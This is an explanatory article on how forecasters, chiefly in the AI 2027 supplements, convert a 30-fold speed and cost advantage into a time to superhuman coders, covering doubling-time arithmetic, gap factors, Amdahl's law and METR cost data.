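# Estimating the gap between human-level and superhuman AI from speed-up factors and doubling times

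## How is an advantage over people turned into a length of time?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often distinguish human-level AI from superhuman AI. Human-level AI does a stated kind of work as well as skilled people do, at about their cost and speed. Superhuman AI does it better, or far faster and more cheaply. Some forecasters express the gap between the two as a multiple, such as 30 times faster or 30 times cheaper. They then use the trend in AI's speed or cost to calculate how long that improvement would take. The calculation is the same as finding how long a deposit takes to grow thirtyfold at a fixed interest rate.

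The best-known use of the method is in the work behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit led by former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding, much faster and more cheaply than its engineers, arrives in 2027. The calculation comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Eli Lifland is one of two research leads at the AI Futures Project. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard University and was a part-time intern at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch added their own estimates.

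### Why the forecast goes on past human level

An AI system that matches an engineer in ability, cost and speed is worth about as much to a company as one new hire. If the same work costs a thirtieth as much, the same money buys the equivalent of thirty engineers, and if each of them also works thirty times faster, the company has a workforce that it could never have recruited. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that merely automating present human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results of a different kind from anything people accomplish.

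The headcount depends on tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Running a trained model is called inference. The inference cost of a task is roughly the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token, so a model can become cheaper at a task if the price per token falls or if it uses fewer tokens.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's daily output equals that of some 80 million "digital workers". But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token of GPT-5's output, so Epoch also made a second estimate. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000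 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two estimates to get 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The interval is very wide, and the figure covers only tasks that the model can do, so it does not mean that the model could fill 7 million jobs. The division matters more here than the figure, because halving the number of tokens that a day's work requires doubles the number of workers that the same hardware can run. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 to run on an hour-long debugging task, for which a software engineer might earn $50 to $100. A system can therefore cost much less than a human on the tasks it can do before it can do all of an engineer's job.

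### Some definitions of human-level AI already include a price

The gap between human-level and superhuman AI depends on how "human level" is defined. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can match any person at almost every kind of mental work, and do so "for no more money than it would cost for a human". Shah and colleagues quote this definition but use a standard from Morris and colleagues, which requires AI to match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks and sets no limit on cost.

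Under Davidson's definition, the first AGI costs no more than a person, so making AGI 30 times cheaper than a person requires at most a 30-fold cost reduction. Without a cost limit, the first AGI might cost 100 times as much as a person, and its cost would then have to fall by a factor of 3,000. Davidson's definition doesn't specify a speed, however, so an AGI that meets it could still be slow at first.

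Surveys of AI researchers use a definition that is stricter about cost. They ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition includes part of the superhuman advantage but doesn't quantify it. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, with no limit on cost. The report attributes part of the disagreement among forecasts to definitions. In one survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that businesses adopt the machines.

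### The formula

The calculation needs only three terms. The gap factor is the multiple by which cost, speed or another quantity must still improve to reach a stated threshold. The improvement factor is the multiple by which that quantity improves in one year on the assumed trend. The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, or a falling cost takes to halve.

Write G for the gap factor and r for the improvement factor. After one year the quantity has improved r times, after two years r × r times, and after t years r^t times. The gap closes when

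r^t = G

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(G) / ln(r), in years.

The doubling time D is the special case in which the improvement is a factor of 2, so D = ln(2) / ln(r). Substituting it gives a second form of the same result, often the easier one to use:

t = D × log2(G).

Here log2(G) is the number of doublings in the gap.

Suppose a system costs as much as an engineer and must become 30 times cheaper, and suppose costs fall tenfold a year. Five doublings make 32, so a factor of 30 is just under five doublings (4.9). The doubling time is 12 × ln(2) / ln(10) months, or 3.6 months. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives 17.7 months. Dividing ln(30) by ln(10) gives the same result in years, 3.401 / 2.303 = 1.477.

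At a growth rate of 10× per year, a gap of 30× takes about 17.7 months to close. The first twelve months cover a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of 3 takes another 5.7 months. Dividing 30 by 10 would give three years, which is too long because the gains compound. For the same reason, a gap of 900×, which is 30 × 30, takes twice as long as a gap of 30×, and a gap of 60× takes only one doubling time longer.

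The equation can also be used to calculate a rate from an observed improvement. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, divides log2 of the improvement by the number of years it took. In one of Lu's cases, the price of running a model that scores as well as GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. That is about 8.1 halvings in two years, or 4.1 a year, which gives a doubling time of just under three months and an improvement factor of about 17 a year.

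### The same arithmetic for task length

Forecasters extrapolate time horizons in the same way as cost and speed. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR gives software tasks to people and to AI systems, times the people, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

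Lifland and Jurkovic took 4.5 months as their central estimate of the doubling time. If the threshold is a task that takes a person one working month, or 160 hours, the gap factor from 15 minutes is 640. That makes 9.3 doublings, and at 4.5 months each they take about three and a half years. (Their actual forecast is more elaborate, since it lets the doubling time change along the way.)

They also added to METR's definition the condition that the AI must finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would. A system that reaches the required horizon therefore already matches or beats human cost and speed, and the 30-fold advantage is a separate, additional gap.

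### What must hold for the answer to be right

The formula is exact, so any error comes from what goes into it. The gap and the trend must be in the same units, the rate must stay constant until the gap closes, and the trend must apply to the capability in question.

It is easy to mix up units in this conversion. METR found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the time horizon about fivefold. A forecaster who sets the threshold at 80% reliability but starts from a 50% horizon therefore underestimates the gap by 2.3 doublings, which is more than ten months at 4.5 months per doubling. Cost and speed are also easy to confuse. If the price of a task falls thirtyfold because tokens have become cheaper, a company can run 30 times as many copies of the system, but each copy may be no faster than before. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in December 2025 that the forecast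 should have used speed and number of copies where it used speed and cost.

A constant rate means that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will be. For time horizons, Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth is faster than exponential, even without AI helping with the research, and a 10% chance that it is slower. In the forecasters' original model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if growth is faster than exponential, and 10% more if it is slower. As an illustration, if costs behaved the same way, starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months, a gap of 32 (five doublings) would take about 18 months at a constant rate, a little under 15 if the doublings shortened and about 22 if they lengthened.

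The calculation also requires the trend to continue past human level. Shah and colleagues looked for principled arguments that AI capabilities would stop improving once they matched the most capable people, and found none. But their evidence is about skill in chess, Go and protein structure prediction, and doesn't show whether prices will keep falling at the same rate.

The hardest condition to check is that the trend applies to the capability in question. Lu sets the 280-fold price fall beside an older estimate, by Hernandez and Brown, that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and warns that the two rates are not directly comparable. The price fall is for using a language model, while the older estimate concerns the computation needed to train a system for a fixed vision task. A 30-fold gap converts to 14 months at the rate of the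 price fall and six and a half years at the rate of the older estimate. Choosing between these answers requires a separate argument, which the formula can't supply, that one of the trends or some third one describes the system whose arrival is being estimated.

Forecasters can't look up the right trend either, because work that no AI system can do yet has no price history. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. Forecasters therefore use rates from easier tasks that AI already does. The formula gives the length of the interval, but until a human-level system exists, the interval's starting date is itself a forecast.

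### Ranges instead of single numbers

Forecasters usually state a range because nobody knows the inputs exactly. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks is 80% likely to contain the true value, with a 10% chance that the value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. Lifland's 80% interval for the step from human cost and speed to the full 30-fold advantage was 1 to 48 months.

His central estimate for that step was 6.9 months, near the low end of his range of 1 to 48 months, because of the shape of the distribution. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled most of their gaps as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The true value is therefore as likely to be more than double the median as it is to be less than half of it. The median is the geometric mean of the interval's ends, which is the square root of their product, and the square root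 of 1 × 48 is 6.9. The ordinary average would be 24.5 months.

Lifland sometimes built his intervals this way. For the step to larger and more complex codebases, he judged the median to be 3 months and allowed a factor of 6 on each side, which gave an interval from half a month to 18 months.

A lognormal distribution suits a waiting time, which cannot be negative but can be very long. For Lifland's interval of 1 to 48 months, the median is about seven months, but the mean is about 22 months, three times as long, because a few very slow outcomes raise it. The median therefore understates how long, on average, he should expect to wait.

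The ends of the interval remain a matter of judgement. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

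## How much faster and cheaper than people must a superhuman system be?

The 30-fold advantage in AI 2027 comes from the definition of one milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). Lifland and Jurkovic define an SC as an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research, in any field the company's researchers work in, and that meets three numerical conditions. The company can run 30 times as many agents (copies of the system working on their own) as it has research engineers. Each agent finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. All the agents together run on 5% of the company's compute, the computing power it owns or rents.

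Coding includes implementing experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the forecasters call research taste. They expected the first SC to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company, but the definition doesn't require it.

### Why 5%, and why finished tasks

Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because they expected AI companies to use roughly that share of their compute to run AI for their own research when the SC arrives. They based this on projections in Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, another of the AI 2027 supplements. Dean put the share at 1% in 2024, 4% in 2026 and 6% throughout 2027. He expected it to level off at 6% because a company with so much AI labour would run short of compute for experiments, which grow from 4% of the total to 35% over the same period. Dean describes this part of the forecast as a best guess.

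A fixed share of a company's compute can run more agents as the company adds chips. Dean projected that the leading company would have the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) in 2025 and 7 million in early 2027. If 5% of the 2025 stock could run five agents per engineer, 5% of the 2027 stock could run 35 for the same number of engineers, even with no gain in the system's efficiency. A company can therefore cover part of the distance to the SC by buying chips, and a forecast based only on falling prices leaves that part out.

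The speed condition applies to finished tasks, and Lifland and Jurkovic note that the agents needn't write or "think" 30 times faster than people. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 used roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens on a task as a person would. With that token use, a system that generated tokens 30 times faster than a person would finish the task nine times faster at the low end of the range and slightly slower at the high end.

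### One definition, three gap factors

If an AI system matches the best engineer in skill and speed, and 5% of the company's compute runs exactly one agent per engineer, a forecaster could put the gap between that system and the SC at a factor of 30, 900 or 27,000, depending on what they count.

Lifland's original estimate used a factor of 30. If the system learns to solve a task with a thirtieth of the tokens, and the speed and price of each token stay the same, the task takes a thirtieth of the time and money. The same improvement makes the system both faster and cheaper, so the estimate needs to count the factor of 30 only once.

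This improvement doesn't add any agents. Each one still generates tokens at the same rate and occupies the same hardware, so 5% of compute still runs one agent per engineer. The forecasters acknowledged in their December 2025 correction that they had missed this.

To run 30 times as many agents, each 30 times faster, the same hardware must finish 30 × 30 = 900 times as many tasks per hour, so the cost per task must fall 900-fold. The FutureSearch forecasters considered this case in April 2025 and thought it too conservative. They also calculated a gap of 180 by assuming the system would already be five times faster than a person at the start, which leaves a factor of 6 for speed and 30 for cost.

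The figure of 27,000 comes from the correction itself, which expresses everything in units of parallel labour: the number of ordinary-speed workers, side by side, who would be as useful as the AI workforce. Lifland assumed that one worker sped up n times is worth n² workers at normal speed. An agent that is 30 times faster then counts as 900 workers, and 30 such agents per engineer count as

30 × 30² = 30³ = 27,000.

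If the exponent is k instead of 2, the gap factor is 30^(1+k). This is again 900 for k = 1 and about 4,900 for k = 1.5.

The rate of improvement must be converted into the same units as the gap, so a gap of 27,000 is not 30 times harder to close than a gap of 900. Lifland counts a tenfold cut in tokens per task as a 100-fold gain in parallel labour, because each agent becomes ten times faster and speed is squared. If tokens become 30 times cheaper and each agent also generates them twice as fast, the budget pays for 15 times as many agents, because each uses twice as many tokens per second. The doubled speed counts as 2², so the total gain is 15 × 2², or 60-fold.

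The size of the improvement needed therefore depends on where it comes from. If all the progress came from using fewer tokens per task, a 164-fold cut would be enough, since 164² is about 27,000. If we counted finished tasks instead of parallel labour, the cut would have to be 900-fold. If all the progress came from cheaper tokens at an unchanged speed, the price would have to fall 27,000-fold. The 164-fold cut also doesn't strictly meet the definition, because it produces one extremely fast agent per engineer instead of 30 fast ones. Measuring in parallel labour treats these two workforces as equal, but whether they are depends on the exponent.

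### What supports the exponent of 2?

There is good reason to think the exponent is above 1. A worker who is ten times faster can do ten workers' jobs one after another, and can also finish a single long job in a tenth of the time. Ten workers have to divide that job, wait for each other's results and agree on how the pieces fit. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch expected AI agents to have the same problem, because even on a narrow project a team of them must work out which approach to try first, who does what and how to combine the results. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* similarly argues that making existing researchers faster should help even where adding more would not.

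None of this gives an exponent of 2. For a thousand unrelated bug fixes, the exponent is close to 1, because a thousand workers can take one each. For steps that each depend on the last, extra workers can't replace a fast one, so the exponent has no upper limit. The right value is some average over a company's coding work and probably changes with team size.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, contains the same relation in reverse. In a footnote, Kokotajlo says the multiplier on serial coding labour is roughly the square root of the multiplier on parallel coding labour. He was spot-checking the model's output, so his remark describes how the model behaves and isn't independent evidence about programmers.

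Two guesses from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement on what happens after the SC, allow a rough check. They estimated that research would progress 7 times faster if everyone at an AI company worked 30 times faster, and that 30 times as many workers would then add a further factor of 3. If headcount always helped at that rate, a 7-fold gain would take about 410 times as many workers. A worker who is 30 times faster would therefore be worth about 410 ordinary ones, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.77.

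This exponent is close to 2, but the inputs are weak. The factor of 7 is based on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who were asked how much slower they would work with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the answer downwards for leading AI companies and then extrapolated it. The factor of 3 came from brainstorming and has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6, which implies exponents from 4.8 down to 1.1. Both guesses also concern research as a whole, where compute for experiments is scarce, but Lifland applied the exponent to coding.

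### Speed and copies compete for the same chips

A company can choose, within limits, whether its hardware runs many slow copies of an AI agent or a few fast ones. To produce a token, a chip must read the model from its memory. Each read serves all the copies on the chip, so a chip running more copies produces more tokens in total. But the chip must also read each copy's stored record of its own task, so adding copies makes each one wait longer for its next token. To make each copy faster, the company can put fewer copies on each chip and spread the model over several chips that read parts of it at the same time.

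Dean worked through both extremes of the trade-off between speed and number of copies for 1,000 units of a specialised chip that a leading company might have in 2027, running a very large model. With as many copies as memory allows, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. When set up for speed, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls about 15-fold.

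Which setting gives the company more useful labour depends on how much a copy's value rises with its speed. If a copy that is 30 times faster is worth 30 slow ones, the fast setting equals 30,000 slow copies and provides far less labour than the crowded one. If the exponent is 2, the faster copy is worth 900 slow ones, so the fast setting equals 900,000 and provides about twice as much labour as the crowded one. The two settings break even at an exponent of 1.79, almost exactly the value implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses, so we can't tell from those guesses which setting is better.

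The trade-off also means that a forecaster can't combine the token price of a chip serving many requests at once with the speed of a chip serving few. In Dean's example, a token costs about 15 times as much in the fast setting. A system could meet the SC's condition on copies in one setting and its condition on speed in the other, without meeting both in the same setting.

Dean projected a middle course for 2027, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second early in the year and 600,000 copies of a smaller model at 430 by the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland used similar numbers. They equated 200,000 copies, each generating about 400 tokens per second, with 50,000 agents that finish tasks 30 times faster than the best people. That many agents would satisfy the 30-fold condition on copies for a company with nearly 1,700 researchers. They therefore count four copies as one agent of the required speed,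 but they give no derivation for this conversion.

### Waiting time limits how fast a task can go

Programmers spend part of their time waiting while a computer compiles code (translates it into a form that the machine can run), runs tests or carries out an experiment. A faster programmer doesn't make these steps any shorter. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the effect on the whole task. If a share s of the original time can't be shortened and the rest becomes n times faster, the speed-up of the whole task is

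1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Suppose a task takes an engineer 40 hours, of which 2 hours, or 5%, are spent waiting for the machine. An AI agent that does the other 38 hours of work 30 times faster needs 76 minutes for them. With the waiting, the task takes 3 hours and 16 minutes, which is about 12 times faster than the engineer, but the SC definition allows only 80 minutes. Even an agent that worked instantly would have to wait the 2 hours, so it could finish the task at most 20 times faster.

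| Share of the task that can't be sped up | Speed-up if the rest goes 30 times faster | Highest possible speed-up | Speed needed on the rest for a 30-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | no limit | 30 |
| 1% | 23 | 100 | 42 |
| 3% | 16 | 33 | 291 |
| 5% | 12 | 20 | impossible |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | impossible |

A 30-fold speed-up is therefore impossible if more than a thirtieth of the original time is fixed. Lifland and Jurkovic mention compiling in a footnote and say that such bottlenecks "can likely be worked around". That may be true, since an agent could, for example, test a small part of a program before building all of it. But they give no measurement of how much of an engineer's time is spent waiting, and the table shows that a 30-fold speed-up is possible if that share is 1% but not if it is 5%.

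Economists reach a similar result for whole production processes. In Jones and Tonetti's "weak links" model, extra output from one task only poorly replaces missing output from another, and one scarce task limits total output even if the output of every other task is infinite. When the elasticity of substitution is one half, the model's formula has the same form as Amdahl's law.

Critics have repeatedly raised this objection to *AI 2027*, including in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. One reply, in the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, is that an SC must by definition outdo engineers at every coding task, including those that hold up the rest, so a system stuck on a bottleneck is not yet an SC. This defends the definition of an SC but doesn't support the predicted date. If the waiting can't be removed, the milestone will be delayed,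 and no trend in the price or speed of AI will be enough to reach it.

The 30-fold condition is much easier to meet if a task doesn't include waiting for experiments to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland count running and monitoring experiments as part of implementing them, and an experiment that runs overnight takes all night however fast the agent is. But when they estimate an SC's effect on research, they treat waiting for experiments as a separate step that the SC hardly shortens.

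The words "on average" in the definition also leave room for interpretation. If half of an engineer's tasks went 12 times faster and half went 48 times faster, the average speed-up would be 30. But if both halves had originally taken the same amount of time, the work as a whole would be finished only about 19 times faster. Waiting affects the number of tasks finished less than it affects how soon each result arrives, because an agent can start a second job while the first one compiles. The delay matters most when the next piece of work depends on that result.

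### Is 30 more than a convention?

Lifland and Jurkovic don't derive the number 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a March 2024 survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. They say the resemblance to their own scenario is coincidental. The employees disagreed about how much this would speed up AI progress, with estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to 20-fold.

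All three gap factors are powers of 30, so replacing 30 with a different threshold would change their logarithms in the same proportion. At a constant rate of improvement, a threshold of 10 would shorten the time to close the gap by about a third, and a threshold of 100 would lengthen it by about a third.

There is still a case for choosing a large number. The SC matters to the forecast because it makes coding so fast that coding hardly delays research any more. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that an SC would speed up coding about 100-fold, counting the extra copies and the skill of the best engineer. They estimated that AI research would speed up only about 5-fold, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

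Amdahl's law suggests that this point comes well before 30. If coding took up half of all research time, making it 10 times faster would speed up research 1.8-fold, and making it 100 times faster just under 2-fold. On this simple model, the choice between 10 and 100 makes little difference to the pace of research but a considerable difference to the forecast date. The estimate of 5 is higher because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect teams to change how they work, for instance by running smaller experiments and catching more bugs before launch.

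### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone to the Automated Coder (AC), which it describes as having "a weaker efficiency requirement". An AC can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. To qualify, an AI running on 5% of a present-day company's compute must let the company progress as fast without human coders as it would with its human coders and no AI.

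In other words, once the AI passes the threshold, a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The new definition avoids several of the old one's problems. Nobody has to pick a multiple or decide how many slow workers a fast one is worth, because any mix of speed and copies will do if the company keeps its pace. Compiling is no longer an obstacle, since human engineers wait for compilers too and the AI only has to match them. And because the comparison takes place in a present-day company, the AI can't qualify just because the company has bought more chips. Of the three numbers, only the 5% limit remains. The AI Futures Project made the same change to its next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the best human researchers.

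The drawback of the change is that forecasters can infer much less from an AC about what happens next. By definition, an SC gives a company a huge surplus of coding labour. An AI that only just qualifies as an AC does the work of the existing staff, so forecasters must estimate separately how much it speeds up coding when people and AI work together. An SC still provides 27,000 times as much parallel labour as such an AC, and more if the company's average coder is well below its best.

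The AC is also harder to recognise than the SC. An outsider with access to the company could, in principle, count an SC's agents and time their work. Recognising an AC would require comparing what the AI achieves without human coders to what the coders achieve without AI. A company is unlikely to stop its coders working to run that test, and the human baseline is disappearing too, because engineers who have worked with AI for years may no longer code as well without it as they once did.

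An AI can also meet one description of the AC without meeting the other. An AI that was brilliant at 95% of coding and useless at the rest could not replace the whole staff, but a company might still prefer it to its engineers if the remaining 5% could be postponed or skipped. If that 5% were essential, losing the engineers would bring the company to a halt, and the AI would not count as an AC on either description.

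## How far from that advantage do the first capable systems start?

The gap factors of 30, 900 and 27,000 all apply to an AI that starts level with a person in cost and speed. In early 2025, AI was already ahead on the software tasks it could do, and a forecaster can reduce the gap by that head start. The head start is measured by the cost ratio, which is the cost of an AI run on a task divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. A ratio of 1/10 means that AI is ten times cheaper. A ratio above 1 means that AI starts behind and must get cheaper to match a person.

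### The starting point in METR's data

Lifland and Jurkovic based their starting point on METR's tests. They estimated that AI was about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, and about 5 times faster on average. The speed estimate came from an analysis of METR's data. They read the cost estimates by eye off a chart, apparently one showing the cost of each successful AI run as a fraction of an expert's pay.

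The chart is in METR's main paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). They valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of an L4 engineer at Google divided by 2,000 working hours. At that rate, more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as a person would have.

The median and the average differ so much because a few runs are very expensive. Suppose each of ten tasks would take $100 of an engineer's time, and AI does nine for $3.33 each and the tenth for $100. On the median task, AI is 30 times cheaper. The batch costs $130 instead of $1,000, which is only 7.7 times cheaper, because the one expensive task accounts for about three-quarters of the bill.

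If the cost ratios were lognormally distributed with a median of 1/30, and more than 80% of them were below 1/10, AI would be at least 13 times cheaper on average. Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate of 5 to 10 times cheaper is lower. Either the chart has more very expensive runs than a lognormal distribution would have, or they read it cautiously.

A forecaster needs the average ratio of AI's cost to people's cost, because the superhuman coder (SC) has to do all its tasks, including those that need the most compute, on the same 5% of compute. A simple average over tasks isn't quite right, because it counts a one-minute task as heavily as a 30-hour task, which costs 1,800 times as much in wages, and METR's main set of tasks contains both. The right figure is AI's total bill divided by the total bill for people. If AI's cost ratio rises with the length of the task, that figure is higher than the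 simple average.

A forecaster who used the median would conclude that AI had already met a 30-fold cost condition in early 2025. One who used the average would conclude that AI still had a factor of 3 to 6 to go, or 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic used the average and cut their estimate for this step by about half as a result.

The head start covers a smaller share of the largest gap factor, 27,000. Suppose a company spends as much on AI as it pays its engineers. If the system does the same work 5 times faster and 5 to 10 times more cheaply, the company gets one or two agents per engineer, each working at 5 times human speed. If speed counts squared, as Lifland assumed, those agents equal 25 to 50 ordinary workers per engineer. That reduces the gap to between 540 and 1,080, so the head start covers about a third of the doublings.

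The speed figure also depends on whether the forecaster counts working hours or calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic count human time in working hours, with 2,000 to the year, but an agent can run for all 8,760 hours. For a project that takes a person several weeks, an agent that is 5 times faster in working hours would be about 22 times faster in calendar time. The definition of the SC requires tasks to take 30 times less time but doesn't specify which kind of time.

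### Failed runs, slow baselines and checking

METR's chart leaves out failed runs, which also cost money. Suppose a system succeeds half the time, every attempt costs the same and the company can spot failures for free. Each success then takes two attempts on average, so a cost ratio of 1/10 becomes 1/5. In practice, a failed run can cost less or more than a successful one. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failures by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had given up early in 16. GPT-4, an older model, had repeated the same failing action in 12 of 31 failures.

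The human side of the comparison also leaves out failures. METR's contractors made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286, and for most of those tasks METR counts only the time spent on successful attempts. This understates the human time needed per finished task. The size of the error is unclear, because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to abandon a hard task quickly and move on to one where they expected to earn more.

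A larger problem is that most of the people METR timed had never seen the code before. As a check, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the staff who maintain one of METR's code repositories, using some real issues from it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

If that difference held everywhere, it would cancel the head start. At equal wages, a system 5 to 10 times cheaper than a contractor would cost between 0.5 and 3.6 times as much as a maintainer. A system 5 times faster than a contractor would at best match a maintainer's speed. The maintainer is the fairer comparison for the SC, since the definition refers to the company's best engineer, who presumably knows the company's code.

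The real correction is probably smaller. METR compared the two groups on only four issues, and one of the contractors' four solutions still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. METR designed its main tasks to require little background knowledge, while the internal issues were ordinary work. Lifland also argues that familiarity matters less on long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the code. A contractor who needs an extra hour to learn it takes 13 times as long on a five-minute fix but hardly any longer on a month-long project.

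Someone also has to check the AI's work. The maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a solution, and they could fix several of the issues themselves in 5 minutes. If a maintainer checks each AI attempt and redoes the bad ones, the AI must succeed more than 70% of the time on a five-minute issue to save the maintainer any time, even if it is free and instant. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because easy issues were quicker to score than the average. On a task that takes a person a day, a few minutes of checking make little difference.

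An SC would presumably do most of its own checking, so its cost should include the tokens it uses to check its work. A ratio calculated from single successful runs omits those tokens.

### Does a new capability arrive expensive?

The METR ratios describe what AI could do in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reliably do tasks that take people about 15 minutes. An SC must handle projects that take people months, and the first system that can do so may cost far more relative to a person than the systems METR tested.

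Jurkovic's best guess was that the first systems with an SC's abilities would be prohibitively expensive, and that their cost would have to fall 10- to 100-fold before they were cheaper than an engineer per hour of work. Multiplying by the 30-fold advantage gives a cost gap of 300- to 3,000-fold, or 8 to 12 doublings, compared with about 2 from the METR average. But he also thought it plausible that developers would never let running costs climb far above human level, in which case the first such systems might be "cheap out-of-the-box". The difference between these two guesses is larger than any of the corrections above.

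In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at the limit of its 50% time horizon, divided by the time the task takes a person. If an agent costs $26 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13, however long the agent takes.

Ord couldn't get this number from METR's total spending, because METR keeps its agents running until their results stop improving, and sometimes well beyond that. He instead used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how several models' time horizons grow with spending per task. For people, cost is nearly proportional to task length, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The AI curves climb at first and then flatten. On each curve Ord marked a "sweet spot", where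 the model's hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

| Model and point on its curve | AI cost per hour of human work | Cost ratio, with a person at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | 1/300 |
| Grok 4, start of the plateau | $13 | 1/9 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 1/9 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | 1 |
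| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 1/3 |
| o3, full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 | 2.9 |

A model's cost relative to a person's depends on how close the task is to the limit of what the model can do. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, which is about 24 times the money for 2.7 times the length. A forecaster could therefore get a cost ratio of 1/9 or 1, depending on the task. At the limit of its ability, the model still fails half the time.

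Ord found that models with longer time horizons had higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He concluded that METR's trend partly reflects rising spending on each task, and that practical use will fall further behind the trend.

The evidence for this trend is thin, as Ord acknowledges. He had few models, calculated no correlation coefficients and didn't plot hourly cost against release date, as a claim about rising costs requires. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer, more capable Grok 4 share the lowest hourly cost, 40 cents, so that pair shows no increase. The high figures are all for OpenAI's models. METR seems to have used estimated prices for these, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. Epoch AI's estimate of $1 to $10 for GPT-5 on an hour-long task also suggests lower costs.

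Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a better test. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, points out that a run can cost more because the AI is doing a larger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or because the AI is spending more relative to a person on the same job. If a system spends $5 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $40 on an eight-hour task, the cost rises eightfold but the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. Progress of this kind can continue indefinitely without making AI uncompetitive, while progress that comes from raising the ratio runs out once AI costs as much as a person.

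Ord's hourly cost already allows for the size of the job, so he and Redwood Research differ only on where to measure it. Ord compares each model at its own sweet spot or near its limit. Redwood would hold the cost ratio fixed at a low level and see whether newer models can do longer tasks at that ratio. It suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of this low-cost kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where developers had probably learned to make good use of much more computation per problem. But Redwood used invented data to illustrate what to look for, so its post doesn't confirm that suspicion.

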